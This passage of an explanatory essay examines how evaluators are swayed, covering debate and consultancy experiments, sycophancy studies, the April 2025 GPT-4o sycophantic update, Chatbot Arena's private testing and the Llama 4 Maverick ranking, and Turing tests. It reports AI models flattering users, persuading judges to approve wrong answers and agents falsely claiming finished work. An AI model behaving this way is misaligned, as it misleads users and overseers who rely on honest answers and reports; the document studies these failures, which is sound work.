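The participants were also giving opinions on policy, not grading finished work, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. An expert who spends an hour comparing two documents has a better chance of catching a false claim. But a much longer document contains more claims to check, and a model can add claims faster than a person can verify them.

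Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. Verdicts collected right after a conversation can therefore reflect opinions that the judge won't hold for long.

### When persuasive arguments help the judge

More persuasive arguments can also make a judge more accurate if someone argues for the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY without seeing the passage. In debate, two copies of a model that had read the passage argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

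Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after a consultancy, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive, mainly through best-of-*n* sampling, with another model predicting what the judge would like. More persuasive advocates made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

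A little arithmetic shows how the same change can have opposite effects. Suppose a consultant is right half the time. Let *r* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the false approval rate. The judge's accuracy is

(*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is 70 percent. If a more persuasive consultant raises these acceptance rates to 90 and 70 percent, accuracy falls to 60 percent. If the consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy falls to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

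In a debate, both sides have the same general skill at persuasion, so that skill cancels out. What matters is how much better a model argues for right answers than for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If *g* is the difference between a model's rating when it defends right answers and its rating when it defends wrong ones, the judge's expected accuracy is

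1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*g*/400</sup>).

An Elo difference of zero gives an expected win rate of 50 percent, 100 points gives 64 percent, and 200 points gives 76 percent. The difference between defending right and wrong answers grew as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests the truth was easier to defend when an opponent could point out mistakes. Consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues think this may be because the models' earlier training had left them bad at arguing for falsehoods, so they had more room to improve.

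This doesn't contradict the results of Wen and colleagues, because the judges worked under different conditions.

| Condition | Wen and colleagues, reading task | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone argues for the other answer | No | No | Yes |
| Judge can read the passage | Yes, for three minutes | No | No |
| Software checks quotations | No | Yes | Yes |
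| How the model became more persuasive | Reinforcement learning | Mainly selecting the best arguments | Mainly selecting the best arguments |
| Effect of more persuasive arguments | More false approvals by people | Less accurate AI judges | More accurate AI judges |

Judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, even though consultants' quotations went through the same check as debaters'. Checking quotations was therefore not enough without an opponent, but it was probably necessary. Khan and colleagues point out that without the check, a debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the passage would have no way to notice.

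They compared different levels of persuasiveness only with AI judges, so they did not directly show that more persuasive debaters make human judges more accurate. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text, and a model that also reasons better than the judge might be harder to supervise. Debate can also fail if the critic learns to exploit the judge, as happened in some of the training experiments described earlier. Most judged evaluations have no opponent to point out errors.

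### Agreeing with the judge

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user in ways the facts do not warrant. A user who asks for feedback on a business plan may prefer to hear that it is excellent, and a developer who trains a model on that preference may end up with one that praises bad plans.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this incentive in data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair of responses by 23 features, such as truthfulness, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose a response.

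Later work suggests a weaker and less uniform tendency. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined three collections of preference data, including Anthropic's, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A response that agrees with a true claim is usually better, so counting agreement as flattery without checking the claim will misclassify some correct answers.

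Even a small preference can matter once a developer trains on it. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. A standard reward model would then score the agreeable answer about 0.2 higher, because log(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. If training includes a penalty for straying from the original model, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

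e<sup>reward difference / penalty weight</sup>.

With a penalty weight of 0.1 (an invented value), the odds of the agreeable answer rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that originally gave it half the time would now give it 88 percent of the time. The 55 percent preference behind this change could easily pass for noise in a small evaluation.

Other rewards can counteract the incentive to agree, including the reward for truthfulness that Sharma and colleagues found. The result depends on their relative strength, and a developer can unintentionally upset the balance.

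### Judging flattery meant for someone else

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used matched pairs of answers, as in the formatting experiment described earlier, to isolate the effect of sycophancy. They wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. For each question, a language model produced two versions of the same answer, one more sycophantic than the other. Both versions were rewrites, so that signs of rewriting would not favor either.

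People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Replacing human judges with AI ones could therefore make a sycophantic model look much better.

The smaller reward models in the same experiment chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but on individual pairs they disagreed with the majority of human judges about 41 percent of the time. Comparing only the overall rates would have hidden this disagreement and might have suggested that the models had learned human taste correctly.

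The human result doesn't show that people resist flattery, because the praise was addressed to an imaginary user, about an opinion the judges had not expressed and might not share. A crowd worker may find it silly when a chatbot congratulates a stranger on a question about modern art, but may feel differently when it praises their own idea.

In experiments closer to ordinary use, Myra Cheng and colleagues had people ask models for advice about conflicts with others, including real conflicts from their own lives. Some of the models took the person's side uncritically and others did not. People who received the sycophantic advice became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice higher, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

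Users rated the sycophantic model higher. Whether it gave better advice depends partly on who was at fault, which people outside the conversation couldn't always know. But a model that takes the user's side whatever happened can't be basing its advice on the facts of the conflict. The other person, who may have deserved an apology, didn't get to rate the advice.

Results from outside judges and from users therefore measure different things. An outside judge can assess an answer without being personally flattered, but may not notice how it would affect the user. The user knows the situation better, but is easier to sway because they have a stake in the answer.

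### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in its tests had preferred it. Users soon began posting examples of the model praising foolish or harmful ideas, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as so flattering that it had become unreliable.

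OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, on April 29 and May 2. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also acknowledged that user ratings can favor more agreeable answers.

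Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the people who tried it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, seemed to like it. The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' vague discomfort against the favorable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

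A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, since the new reward also came from users' ratings. The testers were applying a different standard, not using better statistics. OpenAI also said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Users can enjoy praise in one conversation but find it tiresome, or be harmed by it, after a month.

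OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even when the model's metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try models early and give feedback.

This is OpenAI's own explanation, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings. The ratings may have contributed less than the account suggests, and the combination of changes may have mattered more. The account shows more clearly that the tests favored a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

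### Warmth and clarity as part of quality

One objection is that people are right to prefer warm, clear and confident answers. A patient who understands an explanation is more likely to follow it, and a student who feels humiliated may stop asking questions. A persuasive argument for a true conclusion is usually better than a clumsy one. An evaluation that gave no credit for tone would favor blunt and badly written work.

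Testers can check whether such a feature helps people judge the content. They can take a set of answers, half right and half wrong, and write two versions of each, one with the feature and one without. Each judge sees one version of an answer and decides whether to accept it. Suppose judges accept 70 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones in the plain version, which gives an accuracy of 70 percent by the formula used for consultancy. The invented results below show how two kinds of change in presentation might affect these figures.

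| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Clearer explanation | 85% | 25% | 80% |
| More confident tone | 80% | 55% | 62.5% |

A clearer explanation helps readers recognize good answers and find mistakes in bad ones. A confident tone makes verdicts less informative because readers become more likely to accept any answer, especially a wrong one. Verdicts also became less informative in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the programs became harder to read and people approved more of the faulty ones.

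Confidence could still be a merit if the model sounded sure only when it had good reason to be. The test would not detect this if the writers added the same confident tone to every answer, so testers would also need to check whether the model's natural tone varies with its accuracy. If the model sounds equally certain whether it is right or wrong, readers learn nothing from its certainty.

Praise often makes no factual claim that a judge could mark right or wrong, so it needs a different check. Testers can keep the facts the same and change which side the user is on. If two people describe the same quarrel from opposite sides, a model may comfort both but should not tell each that the other is to blame. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, earlier research found that models validate both sides of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they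 receive. Similarly, a tester can submit the same business plan as the user's own work and as a competitor's. The model may phrase its criticism more gently when the plan is the user's, but it should find the same flaws each time.

A warm reply to someone who is grieving can be good even if it contains no information, because some people want comfort rather than an assessment. In that case, a preference for warmth may be what the evaluation is meant to measure. But if the same person later asks whether a medical symptom is serious, a reassuring tone is good only if it doesn't change the answer.

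## Votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-known public ranking of AI models relies on users to judge answers to their own questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

A visitor types a request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right one is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors know what they wanted, while an outside grader can only guess. But people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, and they can vote without checking the facts.

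### How votes become ratings

Ranking models by their raw win rates would favor those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each AI model a single strength and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If models A and B have strengths *π*<sub>A</sub> and *π*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that A wins is

*π*<sub>A</sub> / (*π*<sub>A</sub> + *π*<sub>B</sub>).

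A model twice as strong as its opponent should therefore win two-thirds of the time. Arena publishes the strengths as ratings on the same chess scale as the debaters' Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. With ties counted as half a win, a 50-point lead gives an expected win rate of 57 percent, and an 11-point lead gives 51.6 percent.

The formula assumes that one number can describe each model. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that this assumption fails for closely related models. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. Two versions of one model probably differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently. Direct contests are therefore the better way for a developer to check whether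 a new version beats the old one. Correcting the formula for related models barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change nothing. No human contestants take part, so no rating on the scale represents human performance. A high rating shows only that voters prefer a model's answers to other models' answers. Finding out whether the model is better than people would require entering human-written answers in the same blind contests.

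The "both are bad" button comes closest to an absolute standard, but that standard has shifted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed level in 2024. People had apparently become harder to satisfy as AI improved.

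### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of 2 million contests involving 243 models and argued that Arena's practices favored a few large companies. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. A company could enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see how each scored, release only the best, and keep the other scores private. The researchers identified 27 variants that Meta had tested before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

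Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to show how much luck can affect a rating. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from picking the best variant, but its results are inconsistent. It gives about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for 10 variants in another.

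The other complaint was about access to data. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of contests on its busiest day, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3 percent. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They also found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

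Appearing more often doesn't raise a model's rating directly, but it gives the developer more examples of what Arena users ask. These examples are useful because some prompts recur; 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of it. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, the AI-judged benchmark. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the time, and the one with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the score fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Training on Arena data therefore made the judge prefer the model's answers more often without adding to the model's general knowledge. It may also have made the model more useful for the kinds of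 requests Arena users make, which MMLU doesn't test.

### Arena's reply

LMArena rejected most of these charges in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulated 100-point gain had nothing to do with Arena, because the researchers had drawn numbers from a bell curve and chosen its width, which determined the result. By LMArena's analysis, private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this advantage shrinks to zero as fresh votes arrive.

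LMArena also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This is a fair objection, because with margins of about 20 points each, identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

LMArena responded to the charge of favoritism by saying that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system could handle. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because users liked getting good answers. Finally, it argued that the training experiment did not show that training on Arena data would help a model win more human votes, because the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge.

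The two sides also argued over the share of open models, whose weights anyone can download, though their figures were close. LMArena put the share at 40.9 percent, and Singh and colleagues' figures for all open models add up to 38.6 percent. LMArena accused them of reporting about 9 percent, but that figure covers only fully open-source models.

LMArena's broader defense was that private tests help developers find their best models, as a good benchmark should. It also stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the company's first public replies because a company could still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest. He wanted Arena to publish the number of variants tested and all their scores.

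### Lucky variants and popular variants

A variant can come first in private testing because voters prefer it or because it received lucky votes. Only a lead that came from luck fades as new votes come in.

Suppose a company tests 50 identical variants, each in 3,000 contests against equally strong opponents, with no ties. Chance will typically move each variant's win rate by about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points. On average, the luckiest of the 50 will score about 14 points above its true rating, which is about 2.25 times the typical shift. Ties reduce the randomness, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is plausible.

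Luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to new ones. If Arena weights all votes equally, an 11-point advantage from the first 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 more and to about 1 point after 27,000 more. If it counts only new votes, the advantage disappears at once.

Now suppose a company tests 27 variants that really differ in appeal, perhaps because some write longer answers or use more emoji. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented value) and the random error is again 6 points, the top variant will on average score about 32 points above the group's mean. By the formula given earlier, 15² / (15² + 6²), or 86 percent, of this lead will last. The company therefore keeps about 28 points however many people vote, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

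Those 28 points are an improvement in accuracy only if voters preferred the variant for its accuracy. If it won by flattering them, its lead will hold up just as well in fresh votes. LMArena said that any sizable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", which is true only if being better liked counts as an improvement. Fresh votes are therefore a good answer to the charge that companies benefit from luck, but they don't address the charge that companies select for voters' tastes.

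The two versions of the larger Cohere model probably differed in appeal, since luck would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time. The researchers had considered both strong candidates for release. Choosing between them by Arena score would have been reasonable if Cohere mainly wanted to please people like Arena's voters.

### How closely votes follow accuracy

Voters usually notice serious errors but are much less sensitive to small ones. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 Arena contests from 2024 and 2025. They had an AI model, GLM 5.2, score every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10 and then estimated how much accuracy, length and other features affected the votes.

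| Comparison, other measured features equal | How often a typical user picks the first answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 7 against accuracy 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy 10 against accuracy 7 | 57% |
| Longer answer against shorter (one standard deviation) | 60% |

In these data, an answer one standard deviation longer than another is roughly three times as long. By the same estimates, a long answer with an accuracy of 7 would beat a perfectly accurate answer of ordinary length about 52 percent of the time. More than half of the answers scored 9 or 10, and an answer that scored 10 would beat an otherwise similar one that scored 9 only about 53 percent of the time. Length and style will therefore decide more contests between models as the models make fewer serious errors.

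Some of the extra length may be useful, and the accuracy scores contain errors. When Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, the two AI judges agreed on whether accuracy was low, middle or high for about 81 percent of answers. Such errors weaken the measured link between accuracy and votes, so these figures may understate how much voters care about accuracy.

Bakshi and colleagues note that the 2024 paper introducing Chatbot Arena found that its votes agreed with expert judgment. But models at the time made cruder mistakes, which ordinary users could catch more easily. A 2026 research review, *Who Defines "Best"?*, concludes that preference-based evaluations favor answers that seem helpful and only weakly reward factual correctness.

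Since November 2025, Arena has also published an "Expert" ranking based on the hardest 5.5 percent of prompts. Arena selects these prompts by their depth of reasoning and specificity, not by the voters' qualifications. People who write such prompts presumably know more about the subject than the average visitor, but they may still miss a subtle error.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417. The announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the model that people could download.

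LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. One commenter quoted in thezvi called the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad" and joked that the way to win was to start by praising the user. Similar sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update that month.

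Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version came 32nd, behind many older models, after Arena added it. Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation, so the gap of 30 places is unlikely to be luck. Voters strongly preferred the version tuned to appeal to them. This doesn't prove that its answers were less accurate, since the ranking didn't measure accuracy. But a company that downloaded Maverick because of its Arena score would have got a model that voters liked much less.

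In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It promised to update its policies to prevent such confusion.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena has since added safeguards against lucky scores and substituted models. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let a company show a score shortly before general release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the models turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released one.

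These rules would not have stopped Meta from releasing the chat-tuned Maverick and keeping its high rank. Companies can still test several variants privately, and Arena sends them the results, along with conversation data to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three, but the current rules include neither change.

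Arena is also a large business. In mid-2026, Arena (2026) reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to its paid evaluation service. In October, investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

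AI developers are among the customers for this service, so Arena has a financial interest in companies it also ranks. A co-founder told the podcast Latent Space that companies can't pay to get onto the public leaderboard or off it. But Arena does sell them detailed analysis of users' feedback, which a developer could use to make a model more accurate or simply more appealing to voters.

Some of Arena's newer rankings do not depend only on which answer people prefer. Since June 2026, it has ranked AI agents partly by what happens while they work, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the agent. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task. These measures can catch failures that voters may miss, such as when an agent skips part of the work but delivers a polished report.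 They still need a reliable judge. Arena uses an AI model to decide whether an agent's commands failed, after finding that its earlier automatic rules had flagged correct tests as failures and missed some real errors.

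## Tests in which AI seems more human than people

Chatbot Arena voters pick the answer they prefer, while the judge in a Turing test has to pick the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Judges now pick some language models as the human more often than they pick real people.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator exchanged text messages with two "witnesses" at once, a person and an AI system, both trying to pass for human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence in the choice and wrote down their reasons. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people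 to take part in research. A 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen), had already reported these results, and the 2026 version adds a 15-minute test.

Every language model received a short prompt telling it to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with practical information such as recent news. Some also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed each reply according to the length of the messages. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

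| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The figures show how often interrogators chose the AI as the human. GPT-4o's low score can't be fairly compared with GPT-4.5's 73 percent, because GPT-4o never received the persona prompt. Without that prompt, GPT-4.5 scored only 36 percent.

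For the 15-minute test, Jones and Bergen replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired, with GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Even with three times as long, they could not reliably tell the human from GPT-5 or LLaMa.

Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50 percent. Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, like the chess and math problems Turing had in mind. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 percent) or how the conversation flowed (23 percent). One cited a typo as evidence of a human, and others said they had gone with a feeling.

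### Reversing the verdicts

A score of 73 percent means that interrogators picked the real human only 27 percent of the time. To be wrong this often, they must have noticed a real difference and misread it, as in the earlier example of the user simulator. Reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73 percent of the time.

Reversing the verdicts requires knowing in advance that they need reversing. For GPT-4.5, the first study would have shown this. The undergraduates, who took part before the Prolific participants, chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 69 percent of games. Reversing the Prolific participants' verdicts would then have correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the AI in 76 percent of their games. The same approach would have failed with LLaMa, because the undergraduates chose it slightly less than half the time, which gave no reason to reverse later verdicts. The Prolific participants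 then chose it 65 percent of the time.

The total variation distance measures how different two sources of conversations are. It is the largest gap between how often one source's conversations have some feature, or combination of features, and how often the other's do. The distance is 0 if the two sources produce every kind of conversation equally often and 1 if they never produce the same conversation. For example, if 60 percent of a model's conversations contain slang and 37 percent of people's do, the distance is at least 0.23.

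An interrogator's accuracy sets a minimum for this distance, *D*. Suppose the interrogator sees two conversations side by side, one with a human and one with the machine. Let *p* be the chance of picking the left one as human when the human is on the left, and *r* the chance of picking the left one when the human is on the right. If both conversations came from the machine, replacing either one with a human conversation would change the chance of any verdict by at most *D*. Since *p* and *r* are each one replacement away from that case, they differ by at most 2*D*.

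If the human is on each side half the time, the interrogator's accuracy is

*a* = (*p* + 1 − *r*) / 2 = 1/2 + (*p* − *r*) / 2.

Accuracy therefore can't be further than *D* from one half, which gives

*D* ≥ |2*a* − 1| / 2.

With an accuracy of 0.27, the distance is at least 0.23. In a live conversation, the distance measures how differently the two witnesses behave under questioning. GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games. Given sampling error, its true win rate could be about 67 to 78 percent, so the minimum distance could be as low as 0.17.

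The true distance may be much larger, because interrogators may overlook most of the differences. At 50 percent accuracy, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero, which isn't evidence that the sources are alike. A 50 percent score in a three-party test shows only that these interrogators, with these questions, did not distinguish the machine from a human, although Jones and Bergen write that a machine with this score is indistinguishable from a human.

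When judges see one witness at a time, they may call most witnesses human, so an AI that matches people may score above 50 percent. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used this format, and interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent. Despite the paper's title, that 13-point gap implies a distance of at least 0.13 between GPT-4's conversations and people's, ignoring sampling error.

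### False signs of humanity

Interrogators compare each witness with their idea of how people and machines behave, so a machine can win by fitting their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) identified several of these misleading cues. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions for job applications, dating profiles or Airbnb host pages, some taken from real websites and others generated by language models. In the three main experiments, readers identified the source correctly 50 to 52 percent of the time. Neither paying them for accuracy nor telling them after each verdict whether they were right helped much.

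The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would predict, so they must have made some of the same mistakes. They associated first-person pronouns and family topics with human writers, although neither was a reliable sign. Grammatical errors and long words made them suspect AI, but both were more common in the human texts. They correctly treated repetition as a sign of AI but gave it too little weight.

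Jakesch and colleagues had other readers mark texts that were repetitive or made no sense, but did not ask them who wrote the texts. A simple rule based on these marks identified the source 58.8 percent of the time. People could notice useful clues, but they did worse when they combined them with their other ideas about AI writing.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which texts readers would take for human and used the classifiers to select AI-written profiles. The classifiers predicted individual verdicts correctly only about 58 percent of the time. Even so, new readers took the selected profiles for human 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for ordinary AI profiles and 51.7 percent for profiles that people had written.

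As with the cover pages in the earlier example, selection favored features that swayed the judge. It also widened the gap between the AI and human profiles from almost nothing to 14 points, which made them easier to tell apart for anyone willing to reverse the verdicts. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen had first tried five prompts and seven language models and chosen the combinations that performed best. They measured the 73 percent in new games, so luck in the earlier trial can't explain it, but the persona may have done best in that trial because it matched what interrogators expected of a human.

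In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave people five poems by a famous poet, such as Walt Whitman or Sylvia Plath, and five imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) describes the experiment and disputes the claim that the poems were indistinguishable. Most of the readers rarely read poetry, but those with more experience did no better. The readers said that something "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the imitations. Porter and Machery wrote, in a passage quoted by PsyPost, that readers may "misinterpret the complexity of human poems as incoherence generated by AI".

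Davis found that a simple rule could separate most of the poems by attributing to ChatGPT any Shakespearean sonnet, single couplet or series of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule picks out about 88 percent of ChatGPT's poems and 12 percent of the human ones, so the distance between the two sets is at least 0.76. The readers' verdicts alone would have given a minimum close to zero. Davis devised the rule after seeing the poems, which makes its accuracy on them less impressive, but it also correctly classified 85 percent of 702 anthology poems as human.

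### Faces and voices

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) found that 124 adults judged AI-generated White faces to be human more often than real White faces. The participants who made the most errors were also the most confident. The effect did not occur for faces of people of color, according to Australian National University's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces* (2023). The university's researchers attribute this difference to training data made up disproportionately of White faces.

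One proposed explanation is that the generated faces were closer to an average face. In the theory that Miller and colleagues draw on, people perceive a face by how far its features are from the average, and faces near the average are the most common. If a generator produces many such faces, its faces could seem more typically human than a random set of real ones.

More recent results suggest that the effect depends on the generator and the conditions. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people judged 20 real faces and 20 made with Adobe Firefly, a newer type of image generator. They saw each face for less than three seconds but were right 65 percent of the time. They judged about 74 percent of the real faces to be real, but only 43 percent of the generated ones. This time the generated faces stood out slightly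 more than the real ones. Participants had also studied a few labeled examples beforehand, so the newer generator may not fully explain the result.

The same participants were right about voices only 54 percent of the time. Those who paid attention to inflection were more likely to call a voice real but no more likely to be correct. Participants' confidence did not predict whether they were right about a voice, though it somewhat predicted whether they were right about a face.

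Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made AI copies of 40 real speakers. Listeners called the copies human 58 percent of the time and the original speakers 62 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Another group heard the same human recordings mixed with artificial voices that did not copy anyone, and called the human recordings human 81 percent of the time.

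The human baseline in these tests therefore isn't fixed. A voice clone that listeners call human 70 percent of the time would score higher than real speakers in the first group and lower than them in the second. Testers have to measure human and machine scores under the same conditions. When Lavan and colleagues played all three kinds of voice to a new group, real speakers scored 72 percent and clones 70 percent. The researchers had also removed breaths, hesitations and clicks from the human recordings, which might have made real people sound less human than they normally do.

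A result can also change when judges see more of the AI's behavior. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), 647 people tried to tell which of two decisions in an economic game an AI had made. In a game that required two players to coordinate, they were right less than half the time. In most of the other games they did no better than chance, but they usually beat chance when they also saw the written reasons for each decision.

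### Passing for human and being preferred

A typo can help a witness in a Turing test pass for human, but it would count against a legal brief. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won because they made the kinds of mistakes people make. Interrogators were also among the most accurate when they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something. Answering every question correctly may therefore make a model seem less human, even if it makes the model a better assistant.

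Judges can prefer a machine's output even when they can tell it apart from a person's. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026), participants rated AI-generated faces as more attractive than real ones but identified them better than chance. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that people detected AI-written moral judgments above chance, partly from first-person wording, yet tended to favor them when assessing quality.

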